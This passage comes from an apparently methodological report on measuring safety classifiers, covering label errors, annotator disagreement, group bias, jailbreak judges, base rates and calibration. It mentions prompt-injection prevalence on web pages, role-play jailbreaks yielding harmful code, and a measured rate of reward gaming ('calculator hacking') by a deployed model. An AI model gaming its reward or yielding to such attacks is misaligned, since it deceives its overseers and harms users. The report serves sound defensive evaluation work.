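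The pooled AUC may be off in the other direction. It combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier gives generally higher scores, its harmless inputs can outrank another's attacks even though each classifier ranks its own inputs well. Results for single datasets avoid this problem. They also show variation that the pooled AUC of 0.912 does not show, since AUC on the mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

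A more basic limit is that the public datasets may not resemble any real deployment's traffic. The harmless half of Fomin's benchmark consists largely of chatbot instructions and emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. None of the five wholly harmless sources contains tool calls, so the benchmark can't measure how often the probe would interrupt an agent doing legitimate work. This also casts doubt on the probe's 98.9% detection rate on InjecAgent with Llama-3.1-8B, because a probe that flagged every conversation with a tool call would do equally well. With Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of the same attacks. Fomin warns that the method can be too pessimistic or too optimistic when the datasets are unrepresentative, and that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

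A random split is also reasonable when an operator trains a classifier on its own traffic and will run it on the same traffic, because holding out the whole source would measure performance on a source the classifier won't face. Meta recommends this kind of training for Prompt Guard 2, and *CAPTURE* trains a separate detector for each of three domains. Such an operator should still test on later weeks and on customers absent from the training data, because a random split would put messages from the same conversation in both the training and test sets. Even then, the test attacks should come from a held-out source, since the operator doesn't choose which attacks it receives.

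Authors without access to live traffic can at least use real users' prompts rather than curated ones. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. For the example service, such prompts would cover the chat window but not the applications that feed the model emails and web pages. Harmless text in those applications is full of instructions meant for someone else, such as a request to forward an attachment by Friday. To support a claim about those applications, a paper needs to report a false positive rate measured on such documents.

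## Checking the labels and the automated judges

Every error rate in a safety classifier paper is calculated by comparing the classifier's verdicts with labels. When a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error and a wrong verdict can count as a success. If a few percent of the labels are wrong, that may not change which of two classifiers looks better, but it can make a claim about a 0.1% false positive rate impossible to test.

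### The effect of a 1% label error

Suppose 10,000 test inputs have the label "harmless", but 100 of them are really attacks. A perfect classifier flags exactly those 100, so its measured false positive rate is 1%, ten times the example service's limit. More generally, if a share ν of the inputs labelled harmless are attacks, and these are as easy to catch as other attacks, then

measured false positive rate = (1 − ν) × true false positive rate + ν × true positive rate.

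If 1% of the examples labeled benign are actually attacks (ν = 1%), a classifier that catches 65% of attacks with an actual false positive rate of 0.1% would have a measured false positive rate of 0.75%. If the researcher raised the threshold until the measured rate fell to 0.1%, the classifier could catch at most 10% of attacks. As with lookalikes, catching more would flag enough of the mislabeled attacks to push the measured rate above 0.1%.

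Even a carefully checked benchmark can contain too many label errors to support a claim of a 0.1% false positive rate. For *ATBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 recorded agent runs, five researchers reviewed every run and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. One of those five runs was unsafe but had been labeled "safe". Fewer than 1,000 runs had that label, so this error would have given a perfect classifier a false positive rate above 0.1%.

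Test sets chosen for their difficulty probably have a higher share of wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found wrong labels on 11.1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 61% of the images that all 66 supervised classifiers got wrong. Safety researchers who build test sets from inputs that existing classifiers get wrong should expect some of the labels to be wrong.

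Rereading the inputs that were labeled harmless but flagged by the classifier takes less work and gives a better answer than estimating ν and solving the equation for the true rate. In the first example there are only 100 of these inputs, and all turn out to be attacks. Estimating ν doesn't help much because the estimate is too uncertain. If a researcher rereads 1,000 random inputs labeled harmless and finds ten attacks, ν could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range much wider than the 0.1% in question.

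### Auditing the apparent errors

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) introduces a classifier for user prompts and reports such an audit. The developers reread 1,420 apparent errors on English benchmarks and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels. They found wrong labels in 77% of the apparent misses, including "Tell me a joke about men", which a benchmark had labelled harmful, and in 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the miss rate of the smaller of their two models from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

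So wrong labels explain few of HaloGuard's false alarms. They would still matter for a stricter claim, since 3% of a 4.3% false positive rate is about 0.13% of harmless inputs. In other data, wrong labels can make correct flags count as false alarms. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026) lists prompts about covert poisoning and planned theft that its classifier flagged but the benchmarks had labelled safe.

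The HaloGuard audit is biased in the classifier's favor. The developers reread only inputs on which the classifier and the label disagreed, and they judged them by the classifier's own policy, so any label they changed improved the classifier's results. If the label and the classifier both wrongly treated a joke as harmful, nobody reread it, and it still counts as a successful detection. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Tittelfitz, 2023) shows that using a model to clean its own validation data leads to underestimates of its error rates, even if the cleaning makes few mistakes overall. Authors should therefore mix the disagreements with a random sample of agreements, and hide both the label and the classifier's verdict from the people who reread the mixed set.

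### When labellers disagree about toxicity

An audit assumes that each input has a right label, but people often disagree about which comments are toxic. Most test sets hide this disagreement by keeping only the majority's answer. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how well classifiers agree with individual people rather than with the majority. Its main case was a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten annotators.

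Some disagreement is just carelessness, so they first estimated how often people depart from their own usual answer. About 100,000 of the ratings came from annotators who had seen the same comment before. If an annotator departs from their usual answer with probability p, two ratings of one comment differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

p = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2.

For comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, r was 29.1%, so p is 17.6%. The next step removes these slips from the votes. If a share q of the ratings are "toxic", the share of annotators whose usual answer is "toxic" is

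q* = (q − p) / (1 − 2p).

After the correction, a comment with six toxic votes out of ten counts as one that about 65% of people find toxic. When the formula gave a negative share, Gordon and colleagues set it to zero, which made the comment unanimous. They then drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares, treated each as a separate right answer, and recalculated the usual metrics.

A toxicity model had an AUC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 after accounting for disagreement among annotators, and its recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Under the same adjustment, a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label had an AUC of only 0.734, so training a better model on majority labels would hardly have helped. On a task with little real disagreement, choosing the intended sense of an ambiguous word, the hypothetical classifier's accuracy was still 99.7%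 after the adjustment.

The size of the drop depends on how one estimates the slips. The imaginary classifier's AUC was 0.806 with a second method, which predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators. Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the highest any classifier could achieve, which isn't quite right for AUC. Their imaginary classifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and a classifier that scored each comment by the share of people who find it toxic would rank comments better. The limit still holds for a moderation system that must either remove a comment or leave it up. The published figures imply a false positive rate of about 2.6% at the imaginary classifier's single operating point, so a claim of 0.1% makes no sense if every annotator's opinion counts as a right answer.

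### Should disagreement be averaged away?

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that researchers oversimplify when they try to minimise disagreement and fix their datasets, because disagreement can come from the annotator, the data or the context. This is convincing for toxicity, because readers of a website differ over what would drive them out of a discussion, and a majority label records only the most common view.

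That argument is less convincing when the operator has a written rule. If two annotators disagree about whether an answer contains usable instructions for making a nerve agent, one of them has probably misunderstood the chemistry or the rule, and a chemist who knows the rule can settle it. Many cases are less clear. HaloGuard's developers called the label on the joke about men an error, but the benchmark's annotators may have had a stricter idea of harm.

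The classifier still has to give one verdict per comment, even when readers disagree. Authors can show this disagreement by reporting the false positive rate on comments that every annotator found harmless and, separately, the share of contested comments that the classifier flags. A claimed rate of 0.1% can at least be tested on the first group. Reporting only that group would be misleading because, as Gordon and colleagues point out, contested comments will still appear after deployment. To show whose views a classifier fits, *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) calculates F1 separately against each annotator's labels and averages the results. This gives someone who labelled few comments as much weight as someone who labelled thousands.

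### False positives by group and language

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some users, such as specialist chemists or speakers of particular languages. On safe prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, the smaller HaloGuard model has a false positive rate of 68.5%, compared with 4.3% in English. If 1% of a service's harmless prompts were in these languages and the rest were in English, the overall rate would be only 4.9%.

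Older research found similar gaps for dialects and for mentions of minorities. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that hate speech classifiers associate features of African-American English with hate. They also tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Google's service had a false positive rate of 39% on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written set of sentences about minorities. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless sentences.

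Some current models still make this kind of mistake. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three language models flagged a sentence whose writer describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three safety classifiers on sentences from the web and compared the shares flagged:

| Classifier | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people | Mentions of men | Mentions of women |
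| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These are not false positive rates, because some of the sentences were harmful, and all of them had already set off at least one filter for toxic or sexual text. The sentences about different groups also differed in content. A simple list of sexual words matched 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, which may explain part of the gap. Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the classifiers flagged. However, they were deciding what to remove from a model's training data, not whether a text was unsafe.

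*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups, to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording. Most of the gaps in false positives between groups disappeared. On the original test set, one model, GLM, had flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. With identical wording, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the original false positives were reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes only for some groups.

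One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Its explanations often described the missed statements as personal dislike. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic only reduced the gap to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless statements they classified correctly) above 95%, which did not reveal the gap.

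Papers need both kinds of comparison. A test with identical wording shows whether the classifier reacts to the group's name. Only a test on the language people use among themselves, including reclaimed slurs, can measure how often their posts are removed, whatever the cause. None of these 2026 tests covers African-American English, so the older findings on dialect show a risk to check for but don't measure today's gap.

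### Three meanings of a positive

In jailbreak research, the labels can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. A "positive" may be a prompt with harmful intent, an attack that works (meaning that the model does what the attacker asked), or an answer that could cause harm. The three often come apart:

| Case | Harmful intent | Attack works | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses a blunt request for ransomware | Yes | No | No |
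| The same request, put as a role-play, yields working code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A request for fake news yields an obvious joke | Yes | Yes | No |
| A novelist's innocent question yields dangerous detail | No | No | Yes |

Labels with the first meaning are reasonable for a classifier that reads only prompts, and labels with the third are reasonable for one that reads answers. Labels with the second meaning depend on the model being attacked, so they go out of date when the operator changes models.

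A classifier's precision can depend heavily on what counts as a positive. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) sent Llama-2 520 harmful requests, each with an adversarial suffix, and labeled 22 of the attacks as successful. An input classifier that flagged all 520 prompts would have a precision of 100% if a positive is a harmful request, but 4.2% if it is a successful attack.

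Many papers don't say what they mean by harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge, a program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack.

### How automated judges fail

Researchers rely on these judges because attack experiments produce thousands of answers. Some judges are classifiers trained for the task, and others are general language models prompted to give a verdict. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested one trained classifier and three small language models on 596 answers to requests from HarmBench. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao took the majority label as correct. About 45% of the answers were harmful. The last column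 shows the attack success rate that each judge's verdicts would have produced, calculated from Gao's results.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The trained classifier rarely misses a harmful answer but flags about 16% of the harmless ones, so it overstates how often attacks succeed. The language models miss many harmful answers, which makes a weak defence look strong. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, a paper could report that 8% of attacks succeeded when the real figure was 45%. Gao also found that text added around a harmful answer could change the verdicts of both kinds of judge.

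Low recall may not be typical of language models as judges. Gao used small models and did not tune the prompt. Of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested, a larger language model, GPT-4o, with a prompt that stated the criteria for harm, agreed best with the human labels.

Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well enough for the trained classifier on this data, where it turns 53% into 44%, but precision depends on how many of the answers are harmful. Suppose a strong defence lets only 4% of attacks succeed, and the judge still flags 16% of harmless answers. It would then report a success rate of 19%, and Gao's correction would lower that only to 16%. A better estimate uses the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR):

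true success rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Even this requires error rates measured on similar answers. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 successful attacks and wrongly flagged only six of the other 992 answers, nearly the reverse of its error pattern in Gao's test. The two studies used different human standards and different kinds of answers, and most of the answers in Wan and colleagues' data were failed attacks.

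Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. Wan and colleagues had one person label the answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3, which gave similar success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, though that gap could be due to chance. The human figures are also limited, because they reflect only one person's reading of what counts as harm.

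### What to report about labels and judges

Four pieces of information let a reader judge the labels behind an error rate:

- **Who labelled, and by what rule.** This includes the labellers' expertise and which meaning of a positive they used. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. If a judge did the labelling, authors should give its version, prompt and cut-off. Requiring the top score on a five-point scale instead of a 3 lowered one judge's attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.
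- **How far the labellers agreed.** Raw agreement is misleading when positives are rare, since two people who each flag 1% of inputs at random agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two students in the study by Stranisci and colleagues agreed on 85% of sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46.
- **What an audit of the flagged harmless inputs found.** Authors should give the false positive rate before and after corrections, along with the number of inputs that reviewers could not decide.
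- **Results by group and language.** Each group needs enough harmless inputs to support its own limit, and the paper should give the counts, because GLM's 10.4% rested on only 13 false positives.

The direction of an automated judge's errors matters as much as their number. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people labelled answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 97 answers with a stored verdict, the judge matched their consensus 94.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. All five errors were safe answers that the judge counted as successful attacks, so it is more likely to overstate the attacks' success than to understate it.

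## Computing precision at the real base rate

A classifier's true positive rate is measured only on attacks, and its false positive rate only on harmless inputs. The people who handle its flags see both kinds of input mixed together and want to know what share of the flags are correct. This share is the precision, and it depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the classifier.

### From error rates to precision

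Suppose a service receives N requests, of which a share π is harmful, and its classifier has a true positive rate of T and a false positive rate of F. The classifier correctly flags πTN requests and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and gives

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

The example service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks. With a classifier that detects 90% of attacks, the result depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

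| False positive rate | Correct flags a day | Wrongful flags a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Better detection would hardly help. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, catching every attack instead of 90% of them raises precision from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate raises it to 15%. The reason is easier to see when the formula uses odds:

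precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × (T / F).

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds that a request is an attack are 1 to 9,999 before the classifier flags it. A flag multiplies those odds by T/F, the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so for half the flags to be right, T must be 9,999 times F. Since T can't exceed 1, reaching that precision depends almost entirely on a low F, which can be at most 1 in 9,999.

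*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this reasoning to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. Even if the software detects every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. Detection matters much less: at the 1 in 100,000 rate, detecting only 70% of intrusions lowers the share of real alarms from 67% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how effective such software can be.

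The values of T and F used in the formula are only estimates from a test. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless inputs, the measured F is 0 and the formula gives a precision of 100% at any base rate. But a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% could also produce this result, and its precision at the example service would be 8%. Authors should therefore calculate precision from both the measured F and the upper end of its confidence interval.

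### Why F1 can reverse the order of thresholds

F1 combines precision with recall, so it changes with the base rate too. In terms of the same quantities,

F1 = 2πT / (πT + (1 − π)F + π).

The invented classifier from the start of the report had three thresholds, tested on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Its error rates at each threshold are enough to work out what the example service would see:

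| Threshold | Precision in the test | F1 in the test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | F1 at 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.82 | 6.5% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 93.5% | 0.94 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

The threshold with the lowest F1 in the test has the highest F1 in live use, by a factor of almost seven. A researcher who tuned the threshold for F1 on balanced data would have picked one of the other two. Accuracy can mislead too, since at the example service a classifier that flags nothing is 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

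Readers can recalculate precision and F1 for another base rate without running a new experiment if a paper reports T and F, or if it reports precision, recall and the numbers of harmful and harmless test inputs. If a paper reports only F1, readers can't recover either error rate.

### Published base rates

Axelsson had to guess his base rate and asked later researchers to measure such rates. Some measurements now exist for online text, and they differ by a factor of nearly 1,000.

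*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) estimates how common hate speech is on Twitter, using all the tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. The researchers drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, 240,000 in total. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Twitter may have removed some hateful tweets before they were collected, though collection took place within about ten minutes of posting.

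OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages come from people in distress rather than attackers, but the precision of a classifier that detects them is calculated the same way. The figures are higher per user than per message, with 0.15% of a week's users having conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

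The precision of a classifier that checks a model's responses depends on how often the model misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT. One kind, a way of gaming the training reward called "calculator hacking", occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses.

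Prompt injections on the web appear to be much rarer. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, mostly in groups of similar pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000.

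The last column of the table shows, for each base rate, the precision of a classifier with 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate.

| What the classifier looks for | Base rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hateful tweets | 1 in 140 | 86% |
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 1 in 2,000 | 31% |
| Responses with calculator hacking | 1 in 2,800 | 24% |
| Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
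| Web pages with injections | 1 in 124,000 | 0.7% |

The web figure needs the most care. A search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently, so the true number of affected pages could be higher. But site owners placed about 80% of the confirmed injections, often to disrupt or identify automated visitors, and more than half of those were in technical headers that an agent reading only the page's text would not see. The archive also counts each page once, whereas an agent may visit the same affected site repeatedly. The rate per site is 285 in 24.8 million, or 1 in 87,000.

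Khodayari and colleagues also had a precision problem in their own search. They confirmed only 12,075 of 27,860 phrase matches in the archive, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Google's threat intelligence teams had the same problem when they searched Common Crawl. Most matches from a simple search were harmless, so the teams passed the matches to a language model and then to human reviewers.

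### Estimating a base rate from random traffic

An operator can estimate its own base rate by drawing requests uniformly at random, having people label them, and dividing the number of harmful ones by the total. This takes many labels when harmful requests are rare. *HateDay*'s 240,000 tweets contained roughly 1,700 hateful ones. Labeling 240,000 requests at the example service would turn up about 24 attacks.

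With a more realistic budget of 30,000 labels, a team might find three attacks. The estimated base rate is 1 in 10,000, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. For a classifier with 90% detection and a false positive rate of 0.1%, that interval corresponds to a precision between 2% and 21%.

Automated graders make larger samples practical. Williams and colleagues used a language model, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. To calculate ratios between rates, they estimated each rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases found in N conversations, so that a category with no cases got a small positive rate instead of zero.

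But a grader is also a classifier, and its false positives can outnumber its true positives when a category is rare. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the true base rate is 0.01%, it flags 0.109% of requests, nearly eleven times the true rate. Measuring a rate of 0.01% requires a false positive rate that is either well below 0.01% or known very accurately. OpenAI warns that for such rare conversations, even small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. Having people read everything the grader flags removes its false positives from the estimate. The estimate still omits the harmful requests the grader missed, which can only be found by checking a random sample of unflagged requests.

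An operator that already runs the classifier on live traffic can estimate precision without knowing the base rate. It can have people label a few hundred randomly chosen flagged requests and calculate the fraction that are attacks.

Difficult test prompts cannot replace random traffic. As a baseline, Williams and colleagues used prompts that had previously made models misbehave to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. For categories whose rate changed by at least half, these prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replaying ordinary conversations with the new model.

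Replaying also failed in some cases. It underestimated the rate of calculator hacking, mostly because the test environment did not reproduce the live one. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 21 times as high. For a monitor with 90% detection and a 0.1% false positive rate, the predicted rate gives a precision of about 1.5%, while the real rate gives 24%.

Researchers outside the companies usually can't sample live traffic at all. They can still calculate precision for a range of base rates and let each operator find its own. For a classifier with 90% detection, the results are:

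| Base rate | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

If attacks become ten times rarer, the classifier needs a false positive rate ten times lower to keep the same precision. A plot of precision against the base rate, on a logarithmic axis, shows how precision falls as attacks become rarer. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version of Axelsson's paper, instead fixes the base rate and plots precision against the false positive rate, with one curve for each detection rate.

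Even an operator who has measured the base rate should compute precision over a range of rates, because the base rate changes. Google repeated its search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. When precision is low, it rises almost in proportion to the base rate, so a low-precision detector's precision could have risen by nearly a third over those months even if the detector itself did not change.

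### Hate speech detectors on an ordinary day of Twitter

*HateDay* also shows how existing detectors perform at a real base rate. Tonneau and colleagues tested open-source hate speech classifiers, Perspective API, and two small language models on their randomly sampled tweets. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases written to probe known weaknesses.

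They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all thresholds. This area is the mean precision as recall goes from 0 to 1. Across detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Part of this drop comes from the lower base rate, not from worse detectors. Random scores give an average precision equal to the base rate, so when 0.7% of tweets are hateful, 9.4% is about 13 times what chance would give. The invented classifier B from the discussion of AUC shows how large the effect can be. It ranks 80% of harmless inputs below every harmful one and can't distinguish the other 20% from harmful inputs. Its average precision is 83% when half the test inputs are harmful and 3.4% when 0.7% are, even though the classifier and the kinds of text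 are the same.

There is good evidence that ordinary tweets were also harder to classify. Offensive tweets without any hate made up an average of 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, and such tweets are far more common than hateful ones. Political hate was also more common on Twitter than in the academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries, so the detectors' training data probably contained too little of it. To separate the effects of these causes from that of the base rate, authors can compare true positive rates at the same false positive rate on both kinds of data. They can also weight the harmless examples in the academic set more heavily, until harmful examples make up 0.7% of the total weight.

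The review workload figures in the same study don't have this problem. When moderators read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they found only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Finding more than 80% would have required reading at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day for English. Because hateful tweets are so rare, reading 1% of tweets corresponds to a false positive rate of slightly under 1%. These results should transfer to other base rates better than the average precision does, though the individual figures are rough. The Kenyan sample contained 31 hateful tweets, so an estimated detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

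### Precision-recall area is not a general replacement for AUC

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against a general rule of preferring the area under the precision-recall curve to AUC when harmful inputs are rare. Their reason is that the two areas emphasise different mistakes. Many researchers recommend this rule. The paper reports a search of more than 1.5 million papers that found the claim in 424 of them, 167 of which cited no source for it.

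Take a random harmful input and put the threshold t at its score. Let F(t) be the false positive rate at that threshold and q(t) the share of all inputs that score above it. Averaged over harmful inputs,

AUC = 1 − E[F(t)],

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) E[F(t) / q(t)].

AUC counts every false positive equally. The precision-recall area divides by q(t), which is small near the top of the scale, so a harmless input that outscores most attacks lowers the area much more than one further down does. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as a result, swapping two neighbouring inputs that are in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount wherever they are, but raises the precision-recall area more when their scores are higher.

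The two invented classifiers with equal AUCs show what this emphasis does. Classifier A can catch 80% of attacks without a false alarm.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision-recall area, half the inputs harmful | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 10,000 harmful | 0.80 | 0.0005 |
| False positive rate needed to catch 99% of attacks | 95% | 20% |

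For a service that blocks requests, the precision-recall area at the real base rate identifies the better classifier, and AUC doesn't, which explains why the recommendation is so popular. But the precision-recall area also ranks B far behind, even though B is the better first filter. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUC when misses are very harmful or when nobody knows yet how people will use the classifier. They reserve the precision-recall area for cases where false positives are much more harmful than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern.

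The condition about fairness comes from a third theorem. When harmful inputs are much rarer in one group than in a second, and the scores for the first group are well calibrated, the single correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve is almost always in the second group. If attacks were concentrated in one of the example service's applications, a team that selected classifiers by this measure could neglect the other applications.

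Their advice on serious misses is only partly convincing for a safety classifier, because AUC doesn't distinguish A from B either. They write mainly about comparing models before anyone knows how serious each kind of error is. A paper that makes a deployment claim can report the relevant operating points instead. If it also reports a precision-recall area, it should state the share of harmful inputs at which that area was computed, because changing that share alone lowers B's area from 0.83 to 0.0005.

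### What a score of 0.9 means in live use

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the inputs with a score of 0.9 are harmful. This can only be true for one base rate at a time. If the scores are calibrated on data with a harmful share of π₀, and only that share changes, the probability p that an input with score s is harmful follows from

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

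When half the test data is malicious, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a request is an attack. At the example service, where 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. A request there needs a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being an attack.

LLaDA-Guard, the classifier introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, has this assumption built in. It estimates how probable a text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, then subtracts the logarithm of the second estimate from that of the first. Converting the result directly into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. The example service receives 9,999 safe texts for every unsafe one, so the logarithm of 9,999, about 9.2, must be subtracted from the result before converting it.

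The usual measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability the classifier gives to its own verdict, and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. If a classifier is 95% confident in every verdict and right 85% of the time, its calibration error is 0.10.

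*Safety Reconstructed* compares 13 safety classifiers on seven test sets. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875. The largest Qwen3Guard model ranks inputs slightly better, but its average calibration error is 0.1384, and it gives substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard does.

Papers should count overconfident mistakes separately because an average can hide them. Llama Guard 4 has a lower calibration error than Qwen3Guard (0.127) but a much worse negative log-likelihood, 1.69 against 0.48. That measure averages −ln of the probability given to the correct label, so a single verdict that gives it a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum. An operator can't remove confident false positives by raising the threshold a little. On harmless sentences with three suspicious words, Granite's 12 false positives had an average confidence of 71%,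 while Llama Guard 4's three averaged 90%. A threshold of 0.8 would probably remove most of Granite's but few of Llama Guard 4's.

LLaDA-Guard's lead on average is less relevant to live traffic than it seems. Traffic at the example service is 99.99% harmless, and on the one test set made up entirely of harmless prompts, five other classifiers, including both versions of Llama Guard, had lower calibration error than LLaDA-Guard's 0.15.

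Calibration can also fail when the input format changes. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested public safety classifiers on records of agents' actions and on policies supplied with the input. Every classifier had a calibration error above 0.30 on at least one unfamiliar format. The researchers point out that many systems use confidence to decide whether to block a request, pass it or send it for review. Harmful requests pass automatically when scores are overconfident, and easy cases fill the review queue when scores are underconfident.

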